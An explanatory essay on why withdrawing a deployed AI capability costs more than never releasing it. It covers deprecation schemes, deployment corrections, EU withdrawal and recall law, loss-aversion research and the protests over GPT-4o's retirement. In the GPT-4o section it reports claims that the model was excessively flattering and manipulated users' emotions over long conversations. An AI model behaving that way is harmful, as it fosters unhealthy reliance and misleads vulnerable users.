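# Why withdrawing an AI capability after deployment is harder than never releasing it

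## What counts as withdrawing an AI capability?

Withdrawing an AI capability means removing or narrowing people's access to something an AI system can do, once they already have that access. A developer can do this by retiring a model or switching off a feature, a customer by barring its staff from a tool, and a government by ordering a service offline. Withholding a capability means never making it available. The difference matters when deciding whether to release a model, because a release looks much less risky if the developer can simply cancel it later.

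Suppose a company trains a model that is unusually good at finding security holes in software. It could keep the model to itself, or it could sell access for a year and then close the service. Either way, nobody outside the company can use the model once the year is over. But if the company sold access, customers have spent that year arranging their work around the model, and some of them are angry. They also still have lists of the holes it found. Competitors have learned that such a model is possible and that people will pay for it. The company also had to decide to shut down a working service that brought in money, a decision it would not have faced if it had kept the model to itself. How much harder withdrawal is than never releasing the model, and how much it leaves behind, depends a good deal on what the company removes and from whom.

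### Models, products and capabilities

What a model learns in training is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, but most people need something more to use it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, makes the same distinction. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 97* page, which reproduces the Act's explanatory text, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components.

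Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, found that regulators and standards bodies are often vague about where an AI model ends and an AI system begins. They collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model". They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus everything else, including the interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that OpenAI offers to the public as a product, and it has used different models at different times.

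Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT shows why the distinction between a product and its underlying model matters for withdrawal. The Italian Data Protection Authority objected to how OpenAI had collected and processed the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The authority acted only against the service, which returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may by then have become part of the model itself, which those remedies did not change.

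A capability is something an AI system can do, such as writing working code or imitating a voice. It depends partly on the model's weights and partly on the rest of the system, so a company can extend it after release by giving the model new tools, or cut off access to it with a filter. A capability can therefore disappear while the model stays in service, or remain available after the model is retired.

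Retirement, or deprecation, is a provider's planned ending of access to a model. OpenAI sorts its models into active, deprecated and shut down. A deprecated model still works, but the company has announced a shutdown date. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page has a similar scheme, with an extra "legacy" stage before deprecation and "retired" as the final stage. Both companies name a newer replacement for almost every model they are retiring, and the replacement can usually do at least as much. Some users may still prefer the old model, as users of GPT-4o did (*What happens when a model people are attached to is retired?*). A provider can also keep a model's weights after retiring it. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its retired models for the long term, and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

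OpenAI's list also includes a preview model specialised in cybersecurity, which shuts down in February 2027. The recommended replacement is "the most capable cyber model available to you." That depends on which models OpenAI lets the customer use, so the same retirement could leave one customer better off and take a capability away from another.

Rivals may also offer a capability that a company withdraws. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, much of what a leading company removes will be free to download within a year or so. The same is true of much of what it never releases, so rivals weaken both options and do not by themselves show that either is easier.

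### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, or on those of a cloud company working with the provider. People use it through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. The model's weights stay on those computers, and the provider can refuse the next request at any time.

Anyone can download, copy and modify the weights of an open-weight model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists the developer's loss of control as a distinctive property of such models. The developer can prevent some further downloads by asking the sites that distribute the weights to stop, but it cannot revoke the copies people already have, and those people can share them over peer-to-peer networks. Developers of closed models, by contrast, can "in theory" reduce, restrict or block access.

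"In theory" is a fair qualification, because even a hosted model may have to be shut off in more than one place. The retirement dates that Anthropic publishes apply to the platforms it operates itself. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers, sets its own schedule for Claude models, and Google does the same for the version it manages. According to the *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* page from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, only Amazon's dates apply to Bedrock customers. A model can therefore be withdrawn from its developer's own API and still be available elsewhere. Withdrawal dates can also differ between a developer's own products. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT well before the API shutdown now set for 14 January 2027.

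### From rate limits to shutdown

Switching a model off is the most drastic form of withdrawal, and a provider has many milder ones. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists possible responses for when a dangerous model gets past pre-release checks, or when a model that seemed safe becomes dangerous later because users find ways to get more out of it. It sorts these responses into five kinds.

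A provider can withdraw a capability from particular users by blocking individuals or groups, or by restricting access to a list of approved users. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company's Daybreak programme offered two tiers of access to cybersecurity models for "approved defenders", people working on the protective side of security. Approval was a condition of access from the start, so this was not a withdrawal. An approved list becomes a withdrawal when a provider imposes it on a service that used to be open to all. O'Brien and colleagues note that this is easier when a list already exists, because the most important customers can keep their access while the rest lose it.

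Limits on frequency cap the number of prompts in a given time, or the number of users or applications. They can remove a capability without any change to the model. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company raises its hourly limit on prompts. The higher limit makes agents built on the model practical. These programs carry out long tasks by prompting the model repeatedly, and under the old limit they stalled a few minutes into each hour. Start-ups build products on them, but journalists then discover that someone is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everybody except a few pre-approved, safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, so most customers lose the working agents.

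Providers can also remove features. They can reduce how much text a model can consider at once, filter its output, or stop customers from fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. In May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. In January 2027 the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new training jobs. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. O'Brien and colleagues also count attempts to train a dangerous skill out of a model as removing a feature, but they caution that training on human feedback, a common method, steers a model away from dangerous output without deleting its ability to produce it.

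A ban on a use forbids some of the things people do with a model but leaves the model available. Such bans appear in developers' terms of use and in legislation. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page describes an amendment to the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, that prohibits AI systems from generating intimate images of people without their consent. Image generation itself remains lawful.

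Full shutdown is the last kind, and it also has degrees. A company can take a model off the market, cut the power to the machines that run it, destroy the weights and everything associated with them, or bar its return until an independent reviewer approves. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a language model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues caution against inferring too much from these cases, because hardly anyone had come to depend on either model in so short a time. They worry that companies will be less willing to act once a model is built into many other products.

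Providers can combine these measures, for example by letting outside auditors keep a feature that everyone else loses. Almost all of them assume a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their scheme, on the ground that the restrictions would be largely unenforceable there. Their steps for preparing and carrying out a correction bear on a separate matter, *How can a deployment be built so that it can be undone?*

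### "Withdrawal" and "recall" in EU law

The AI Act defines withdrawal more narrowly. On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, "withdrawal" is defined as any measure that aims to stop an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. "Recall" is defined there as any measure that aims to get a system back from its deployers, take it out of service, or disable its use. The 2026 amendment changed neither definition, as the marked-up text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* page shows.

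Legal withdrawal stops further supply, while recall reaches the systems that customers already have. The distinction comes from physical goods, where clearing the shelves and collecting sold items are separate jobs. For a hosted model the two are nearly the same, since the developer can cut off new and existing customers at once. For an open-weight model they are completely separate. Deleting the download page is close to a legal withdrawal, but a recall would need the cooperation of everyone who kept a copy.

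The broad sense of withdrawal covers both legal terms and more. It includes partial steps such as a lower rate limit, which EU law treats separately. The European Commission's *Article 83* page lists restricting and prohibiting a system alongside recalling and withdrawing it. The broad sense also includes taking a chatbot away from someone who uses it at home. The Act defines a "deployer" as a person or body using a system other than for personal, non-professional activity, so the definition of recall, read literally, does not mention home users.

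The two legal definitions also refer only to AI systems. But according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to "withdraw or recall the model". Readers must work out how the definitions apply to models, and Sun and colleagues found the boundary between systems and models unsettled.

### What "harder" can mean

People who say that removing a capability is harder than never releasing it may have different obstacles in mind. Sometimes removal is technically impossible, because no order from the developer or a court will erase the weights from every computer that holds them. *Can a released model be taken back?* covers this problem.

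More often removal is possible and costs more than withholding would have. Software breaks, staff have to test and adopt a replacement, and people lose something they had come to value. O'Brien and colleagues expect this cost to grow as more people adopt a model and as they put it to more sensitive uses. The psychological side of the cost belongs to *Why does losing something weigh more than never having had it?*, and to the case of GPT-4o; the organisational side belongs to *What does removal cost the organisations that rely on a model?*

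Political or commercial obstacles can also block removal, even when it is technically possible and its total cost may be small compared with the harm avoided. Whoever could act has reasons not to, or lacks the authority. A company that pulls a model risks its reputation, its revenue and perhaps a lawsuit, while a less cautious competitor picks up its customers. Regulators face pressures and legal hurdles of their own (*Why do regulators find it harder to remove a product than to refuse one?*). Costly removals are often blocked, but not always, because a government can force one through. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a test case (*What happened when governments ordered deployed models offline?*).

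The difficulty of removing a capability is also different from its residue, meaning the effects that remain after removal. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a model that has produced a design for a pathogen. The provider may be able to cut off access within minutes, but if the design is already circulating, doing so can't contain that incident and only prevents the next one. A hospital's scheduling assistant might be hard to remove but leave few effects once the staff have settled into another tool.

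With open weights the two problems coincide, because the thing that nobody can remove is also the thing that stays behind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of such models as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after release, and accordingly calls for tools to trace harmful models already in circulation. How heavily a developer should count residue of this kind before it decides to release anything is the subject of *How much should irreversibility weigh in a decision to release?*

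## Why does losing something weigh more than never having had it?

Someone who loses a capability ends up with much the same tools as someone who never had it, but usually minds much more. Psychologists and economists have three overlapping names for this. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The endowment effect is the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it. Status quo bias is a preference for keeping things as they are merely because they are that way. Loss aversion is a common explanation of the other two, though not the only one.

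### Coffee mugs and office moves

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment with coffee mugs. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave a mug that sold for $6 to every other student in a class of 44. Owners marked on a form whether they would sell at each of a series of prices, and the other students marked whether they would buy. The class did this four times, and the trades from one randomly chosen round were carried out. Since chance had decided who got a mug, about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands, but no more than four did in any round, and in one round only one did. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer would pay $2.75 in the first round and $2.25 in the others.

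The researchers also checked whether confusion or overstated values could explain the result. The same students had first traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a fixed sum, and those trades went almost exactly as theory predicts, so the students understood the rules. In another experiment, with 59 students, the researchers drew the price at random so that nobody could gain by overstating what a mug was worth to them. The median value of a mug was still $5.75 for owners and $2.25 for buyers.

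A further experiment added a group of "choosers", who had no mug and decided at each price whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Owners and choosers would both go home with either a mug or cash, but the median owner valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87. Most of the gap between owners and buyers therefore came from reluctance to give up the mug, and very little from reluctance to spend money. Of the groups in these experiments, the choosers most resemble people from whom a developer has withheld a capability.

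Status quo bias appears even in decisions that don't involve a possession. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, asked students to imagine running a consulting firm. One group of 58 started with offices in an older building and named the largest rent increase they would accept to move to a newer, better-located one. Another 75 started in the newer building and named the rent cut they would need to move to the older one. In both versions, the new landlord paid for the move. On average, the group that started in the older building valued the difference between the offices at 10.1% of the newer building's rent, while the group that started in the newer building valued it at 22.4%.

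These questions were hypothetical, with no money at stake, but the general finding has held up fairly well. *Revisiting status quo bias* tested four of the original scenarios, though not the office move, on two samples of just over 300 Americans each and found strong support in three of them.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser doubted that loss aversion fully explained status quo bias, because the bias also appeared in questions that did not mention gains or losses, such as the choice of a car's colour. They suggested that people regret a bad result more when it follows from a change than from doing nothing. A manager may also avoid reversing a decision because that would suggest it was a poor one.

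Both motives could affect an AI developer as much as its users. The same reluctance to act favours keeping an unreleased model in the laboratory and a released one in service. Lawmakers also favour existing arrangements when they exempt products already on the market from new rules (*Why do regulators find it harder to remove a product than to refuse one?*).

### Putting a number on a loss

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built loss aversion into prospect theory, their account of how people choose. In the theory people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is usually what they have now. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to the choices that 25 graduate students made between gambles. With the median values from that study, the felt value *v* of a change of *x* dollars is:

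- for a gain: *v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88
- for a loss: *v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88

Because the exponent is below 1, each additional dollar counts for slightly less than the last. The loss coefficient of 2.25 means that a loss weighs two and a quarter times as much as a gain of the same size.

Suppose a company adds a free feature that is worth $100 to a user, and later removes it. Gaining the feature has a felt value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5. Losing it has a felt value of −2.25 times that, or about −129.5. The two felt values sum to about −72, although the user is back where they started. If the company had never released the feature, the sum would have been zero. To make up for the removal, the company would have to give the user something new worth about $251.

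The company may still have been right to release the feature, because the sum counts only its arrival and removal and leaves out the benefit of using it in between, which might be worth far more. The sum also assumes that the user had come to see the feature as theirs. Someone who thought of it as a one-month trial may never have shifted their reference point, so removing it would only end a gain. With mugs, the shift seemed to happen almost at once. But Kahneman and colleagues had the impression from informal pilot studies that the effect was weaker when people had a right to receive something later than when they had it in hand. If that carries over to software, cancelling an announced feature should hurt less than removing one that people already use.

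### Are people really loss averse?

Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that the mug results came largely from students misunderstanding the experiment. They first reproduced the gap with procedures like the original ones. When they added careful training, paid practice rounds, anonymity and a pricing rule that rewarded honest answers, the gap for mugs disappeared. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden (2011) also found no significant gap for mugs under these procedures, but they did find one for lottery tickets. Dietmar Fehr, Rustamdjan Hakimov and Dorothea Kübler (2015) used the same procedures but found a gap for mugs.

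David Gal and Derek Rucker argued more broadly in 2018 that losses do not in general weigh more than gains, and that much of the supposed evidence shows only inertia. According to Wikipedia's *Endowment effect* article, Gal's version of this argument is that neither owners nor buyers have a precise value for a mug in mind, so there is a range of prices at which neither has much reason to trade and both keep what they have. The choosers' valuations fit this account poorly. Choosers had no existing position to stick to, so if inertia held back owners and buyers equally, the choosers' valuations should have fallen about halfway between the other two groups'. Instead they were close to the buyers'.

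Replies to Gal and Rucker mostly accept that loss aversion varies but defend its existence. Kellen Mrkva and colleagues (2020) found it in several large samples, though it was weaker among people who knew more about the product. Alexander Brown and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 published estimates of the loss coefficient and found an average a little below 2. The effect is probably real, but 2.25 is only a rough guide to its size.

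Inertia and loss aversion both predict that users will keep a model if given the choice, but they differ on what happens when a provider removes it anyway. Users who stayed out of inertia may hardly miss the old model once they have switched, while removal hurts loss-averse users even when the replacement is just as good. Protest before a withdrawal fits both explanations, so how users feel a few months afterwards is better evidence.

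### Being told you can't have it

People can also resent the removal itself. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that when someone takes away a freedom people believe they have, they want it back and find the forbidden option more attractive. He called this psychological reactance. After Miami banned phosphate detergents in the early 1970s, Michael Mazis and colleagues surveyed shoppers there and in Tampa, where the detergents stayed on sale. The Miami shoppers rated phosphate detergents as more effective than the Tampa shoppers did. A comparison of two cities can't exclude other causes, and some people in Miami may have found the substitutes worse.

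New Coke is a more famous but ambiguous case. In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its formula with a sweeter one that had beaten it in blind taste tests. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, says that customers objected to the withdrawal of the old drink, not to the taste of the new one. The company brought the old formula back, and by the time of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's article it was outselling the new one three to one. Attachment to a familiar brand would explain this about as well as reactance does.

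Reactance depends on people believing they had the freedom in the first place. The public therefore has little to react against when a developer quietly withholds a model, whereas removing a released model takes away an option people were using. Some users who protested the removal of GPT-4o objected to losing the ability to choose a model, apart from any attachment to GPT-4o itself (*What happens when a model people are attached to is retired?*).

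### The price of a month without AI

In a 2025 newspaper article quoted in the blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans would want to be paid an average of $98 to go without generative AI for one month. Multiplied by 82 million users and 12 months, that came to about $97 billion a year.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues describe the method in a later paper, *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). They asked each respondent whether they would give up all tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for a month in exchange for a single sum, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The average valuation was $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. The median was much lower, at about $3 and then about $11. Individual valuations had fallen slightly by July 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's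 *What is generative AI worth?* page.

Withdrawing these tools would be a small loss for most people and a large one for a minority, and that minority is likely to include many of the people who protest. In March 2026, half of all users would have given the tools up for less than the price of a lunch, but 12% of respondents refused even $500. If each refusal counts as exactly $500, those respondents account for about $60 of the $124.50 average.

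Nobody in these surveys gave anything up, so the answers may not match what people would do. The question also covered every AI tool at once, whereas a company that withdraws one model normally leaves its customers with a newer one and several competing models. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuation between users of different tools, and thought the tools might be close substitutes for the average user. Kahneman and colleagues had similarly argued that owners of any good will not be reluctant to sell it if a perfect substitute is available for less. Losing one model should therefore matter far less to most users than losing all of them.

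The surveys did not ask what people would pay to get access, so they don't measure the asymmetry directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked about giving up the tools because respondents already had them, and because earlier research had shown that the two kinds of question give different answers. Loss aversion is one reason for the difference. Another is that people's budgets limit what they can pay. A student with $40 to spare each month cannot offer $200 for a chatbot, but can turn down $200 to give one up. People also learn to get more out of a tool as they use it, so a programmer who has spent a year working out what a model is good at can rationally value keeping it more than a newcomer values getting it.

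### Is the asymmetry a mistake?

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to detect status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Their test is to ask people who object to raising human intelligence by safe medical means whether lowering it would be good. If they say no, they are claiming that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few of the possible levels can be better than those on either side, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. If the objectors can't explain why it is, there is reason to suspect bias.

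The test works for anything that comes in degrees, including the limits on an AI model. Suppose a provider filters some of the help its model gives with hacking, and a manager opposes both a stricter and a looser filter. The manager might have a good reason, such as that customers have adapted their work to the present filter and any change would disrupt them. Bostrom and Ord call this the argument from transition costs. They accept that the difficulty of changing can justify keeping things as they are, and give the American reluctance to adopt metric units as a possible example. But they warn that this difficulty is easy to exaggerate, because people go through it once while the benefits of a change continue.

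Their double reversal test is meant to account for such costs. In their story, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will slightly lower everyone's intelligence. A permanent gene therapy would offset the damage, and it seems obvious that people should use it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its old level unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would put the poison back. But letting intelligence rise has the same result as using the therapy when there was no poison, so using it then must have been a good idea too.

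A similar story can test resistance to withdrawal. Users find a trick that gets more hacking help out of the model, so the provider tightens the filter to bring the help back to its old level. Later the trick stops working, and with the tighter filter the model gives less help than it did originally. Should the provider loosen the filter? If the manager says no, it is hard to see why tightening it would have been wrong before anyone found the trick. If the manager says yes because defenders need the lost help, that is a claim about the filter's effects, which people can check.

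Neither test covers every way a withdrawal can be wrong, because Bostrom and Ord judge only consequences and set aside duties that might hold regardless of them. A provider that breaks a promise to keep a model running until a certain date wrongs the customers who relied on that promise. It would not have had this duty to them if it had never released the model. Reliance is also a consequence of release, and often an expensive one (*What does removal cost the organisations that rely on a model?*).

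Nebel goes further and argues that a bias towards the status quo can itself be rational. The argument draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that people have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even when they could replace them with something equally good or better. For a parent whose children died, having others would not make up for the loss. But Nebel doubts that this reasoning applies to Coca-Cola, since the old drink was not valuable for its own sake, and the same doubt applies to most software. The argument therefore gives little support to someone who wants to keep an old coding model when a better one is available.

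Bostrom and Ord allow that owners in the mug experiments may have grown fond of their mugs, which isn't an error. Similarly, if withdrawing a model will upset its users, their distress is a real harm, and the decision-maker should count it. The decision-maker may still misjudge how large that harm is, since people tend to overestimate how long their emotional reactions will last. Nor should the decision-maker count the distress and then add further weight just because the model is already in service.

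### Telling bias from real cost

A developer can start by asking whether it would release the model today, knowing what it now knows, if the model had never been out. If it would, the model can stay. If it would not, but still wants to keep the model available, something about the release must explain the difference. The developer should be able to say what that is, for instance the work of moving customers to another model, or a promise about how long the service would last.

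Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right without any expense or effort, changing every road sign and every driver's habits overnight. Someone who still objects can't be worried about the burden of switching. The developer can imagine the same genie moving all its customers to a replacement and releasing the developer from its promises. If the wish to keep the old model disappears, it came from the burdens of withdrawal, which the developer can estimate. If the wish remains and nobody can say what the old model does better, it is probably bias.

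Even when withdrawing a model has real costs, they can be weighed against the harm it would prevent. Suppose a model does $3 million more harm than good each year, and moving its customers elsewhere would cost $5 million once. Removing it would pay for itself in 20 months. Giving customers six months' notice would add $1.5 million of harm, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the cost of the move by more than that.

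## What happens when a model people are attached to is retired?

OpenAI has removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. The first time, in August 2025, it restored the model within days after users protested that they had lost something closer to a friend than a piece of software. The second removal, in February 2026, has not been reversed, although a small campaign to bring the model back was still going in October. Because the company, the model and many of the users were the same both times, comparing the two removals helps show when attachment can stop a withdrawal.

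### Two removals in six months

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. People could speak to it and interrupt it, and many users found its writing warm and relaxed. According to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other model since the original. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy for the launch demonstration.

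When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took questions on Reddit, many users complained about GPT-5 and asked for the old model, GPT-4o. "ok, we hear you all on 4o," Altman wrote, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026). Within days, paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o again. Altman said OpenAI would look at how many people used it when deciding how long to keep it.

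OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, and from September even those who selected it did not always get it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a conversation about "sensitive and emotional topics". Users petitioned against this too, but the switching continued, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report on the campaign to save GPT-4o by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). In effect, OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4o from many of the conversations in which people were likely to value it most.

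On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, along with several other models. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it until 3 April inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular job), according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* page. Ordinary subscribers had 15 days' notice. Developers using the API had months, as the dates on OpenAI's *Deprecations* page and in the company's latest schedule show:

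| Form of access | Notice given | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, paying subscribers | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 |
| API, the version that followed ChatGPT's | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
| API, the original May 2024 version | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| API, the two remaining main versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |

The version closest to the one people knew from ChatGPT left the API only four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. OpenAI had planned to issue that version's improvements as a permanent, dated release, but had not done so by the time of Wu's study. The last two versions date from August and November 2024, and OpenAI is shutting them down with three months' notice. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. A user on OpenAI's developer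 forum complained in a thread title of a shutdown "without required notice".

### One user in a thousand

OpenAI (2026) said in January that it was retiring GPT-4o because newer models offered more of the warmth and creative help that users had missed, along with settings for tone, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users.

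A petition to keep GPT-4o available had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026, 量子位 reported. It began in April 2025, months before the first removal, and passed 20,000 after the January announcement. The petition doesn't measure the same thing as OpenAI's percentage, because people sign once and may not use the model every day. The two figures are still compatible, since the total would be about the same if a quarter of the 100,000 daily users had signed.

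Campaigners dispute the percentage. In a second petition, which asked OpenAI to release the weights and had attracted 472 signatures by October, they objected that free users could not select GPT-4o and that ChatGPT had been moving everyone else to GPT-5 automatically. The point about free users is a good one. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had a choice. Even then, 98% of the people who could have picked GPT-4o on a given day used something else. The automatic switching matters less, since someone who cared a lot about GPT-4o would presumably have switched back. But it did change the default, so people who never touched the settings now got GPT-5 instead of the GPT-4o they had been getting before August.

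OpenAI also had safety reasons to retire GPT-4o. In April 2025 it had rolled back an update that made the model too flattering (*How can a deployment be built so that it can be undone?*). It later described GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. Families began suing the company in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations.

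That month a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who posts as "roon", called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. VentureBeat reported a related argument from inside the company, that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of the problem because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. The argument has some force, but by the same reasoning, people defending any popular product would be evidence against that product. To tell harmful dependence from ordinary liking, someone would have to look at how the users were doing, and their protest posts are a poor guide to that.

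### What did the protesters say they had lost?

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first protest using public English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. After removing duplicates, two researchers read and coded all 1,482 posts, which came from 381 accounts. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, and about 27% described an emotional bond with it. These figures include the 6% that described both, so about two-thirds mentioned neither. One person who ran a creative business called the loss of the model without notice "a huge blow to business". A student had told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

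Other users minded losing the choice of model. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one of them wrote. Lai scored each post from 0 to 3 for how forcefully it described a loss of choice, and checked whether posts with higher scores more often used the language of rights, consent and having a say. Lai concludes that taking away users' choice played a key part in turning private grievances into a collective protest about rights, as one would expect from reactance (*Why does losing something weigh more than never having had it?*).

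This conclusion sounds stronger than the evidence for it. Lai treats the pattern as an association, not as proof of cause, and searching the posts for listed phrases missed many relevant posts. The two measures are also close in meaning, even though no phrase counted towards both. Someone who complains that OpenAI took away a choice is already close to claiming a right to choose.

Wu followed the same hashtag for much longer, from August 2025 to the end of March 2026, a period that covered both removals. The study used 61,846 original posts in several languages. Wu defined and tested a set of categories, then used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the retired model, to sort the posts by theme, the reason given for keeping GPT-4o, and what the writer wanted done. Some users valued a way of interacting, or a relationship, that had developed over months of use. Others argued that the replacement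 was inadequate or that OpenAI's decisions were unreasonable. Besides the model's return, users made demands about how OpenAI should manage its models from release to retirement.

Wu concludes that a newer version of a model may not replace the older one for its users, even when it does so technically. This suggests that withdrawing a model can be a significant loss to users even when a better one is available. The replacement can match the old model on every test its provider runs and still lack something a particular user relied on.

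In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared Japanese and English posts from the first 48 hours, mostly on X. The sample was only 150 posts. Emotional attachment appeared in 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the 76 English ones (38%), a difference far too large to be due to chance. Naito attributes it to culture, arguing that Japanese users tend to express a loss as the end of a relationship, while English speakers turn more to protest and jokes. The difference could also come from who uses X in each country or which posts the search terms picked up. Lai's figure for emotional attachment in English was lower, at 27%, which shows how much these percentages depend on how researchers select and code posts.

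Naito also argues that attachment shortens the time in which regulators and providers can act. Soon after launch, few people have bonded with a model, so changing it upsets few of them. As more users become attached, they come to experience any forced change, even one made for safety, as the loss of a companion. The provider then has commercial reasons to keep the old model longer than it otherwise would, and regulators have political reasons to leave it alone. If this is right, a model is easiest to restrict just after release, when the least is known about its risks.

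The 150 posts support only the first part of this argument, that many people were attached. Naito did not study how regulators or companies respond. OpenAI's reversal in August fits the argument well, but its firmness in February suggests that the opportunity to act can return.

### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They scripted 14 conversations in which a user talks about subjects such as grief, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and ran each one five times with GPT-4o and with two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An AI judge then scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, differences small enough to be due to chance.

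Two other scores did change. The later models were better at recognising a crisis, with the average rising from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. The gap was widest in a conversation with a child who was self-harming, where GPT-4o scored 3.6 in the early messages and GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. The later models were somewhat worse at holding back from advice best left to professionals, and the average fell from 9.70 to 9.28.

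Keeman and Keeman infer that users mistook a more alert model for a less empathetic one. That may be so, but their experiment can't rule out that the users were right. It did not include GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, the models that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT for subscribers. The three models it did test all scored close to the top of the scale, so differences between them would be hard to detect. Each test conversation lasted only ten messages, whereas many protesters had talked to GPT-4o for months. No users took part; an AI judge rated the replies for empathy, so the study did not measure whether anyone felt understood. OpenAI accepted that some users preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and changed later models in response.

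The crisis scores are more worrying because they suggest that people may defend a model that serves them badly in an emergency. Most users know how a model talks to them but never see how it handles a child in danger.

### When the product is a companion

Withdrawals by companies that sell AI companionship provoked similar grief before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which it had offered as a general-purpose assistant. In 2023 the company behind Replika, an app that gives each user an AI friend or partner, removed erotic role-play. Keeman and Keeman summarise a study of Replika's users by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School. Users were more satisfied with their relationship with the app than with most of their human relationships, and ranked only close family above it. About 37% called their Replika a partner. When an update abruptly changed how it behaved, users reported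 loss and betrayal.

Lai describes another study of the same change, in which users equated the removal of the feature with their companion's death. Yet the app was still running, and most of its functions were unchanged. Whether a partial withdrawal hurts users much less than a shutdown depends on whether they think the companion is still the same one afterwards.

Soulmate, a rival companion app, closed altogether. Jaime Banks studied its users and found that they described the closure as a deletion, a departure or a death. Those who thought their companion's personality could move to another service coped by trying to "reincarnate" it there, while those who thought it was bound to the app mourned it as dead.

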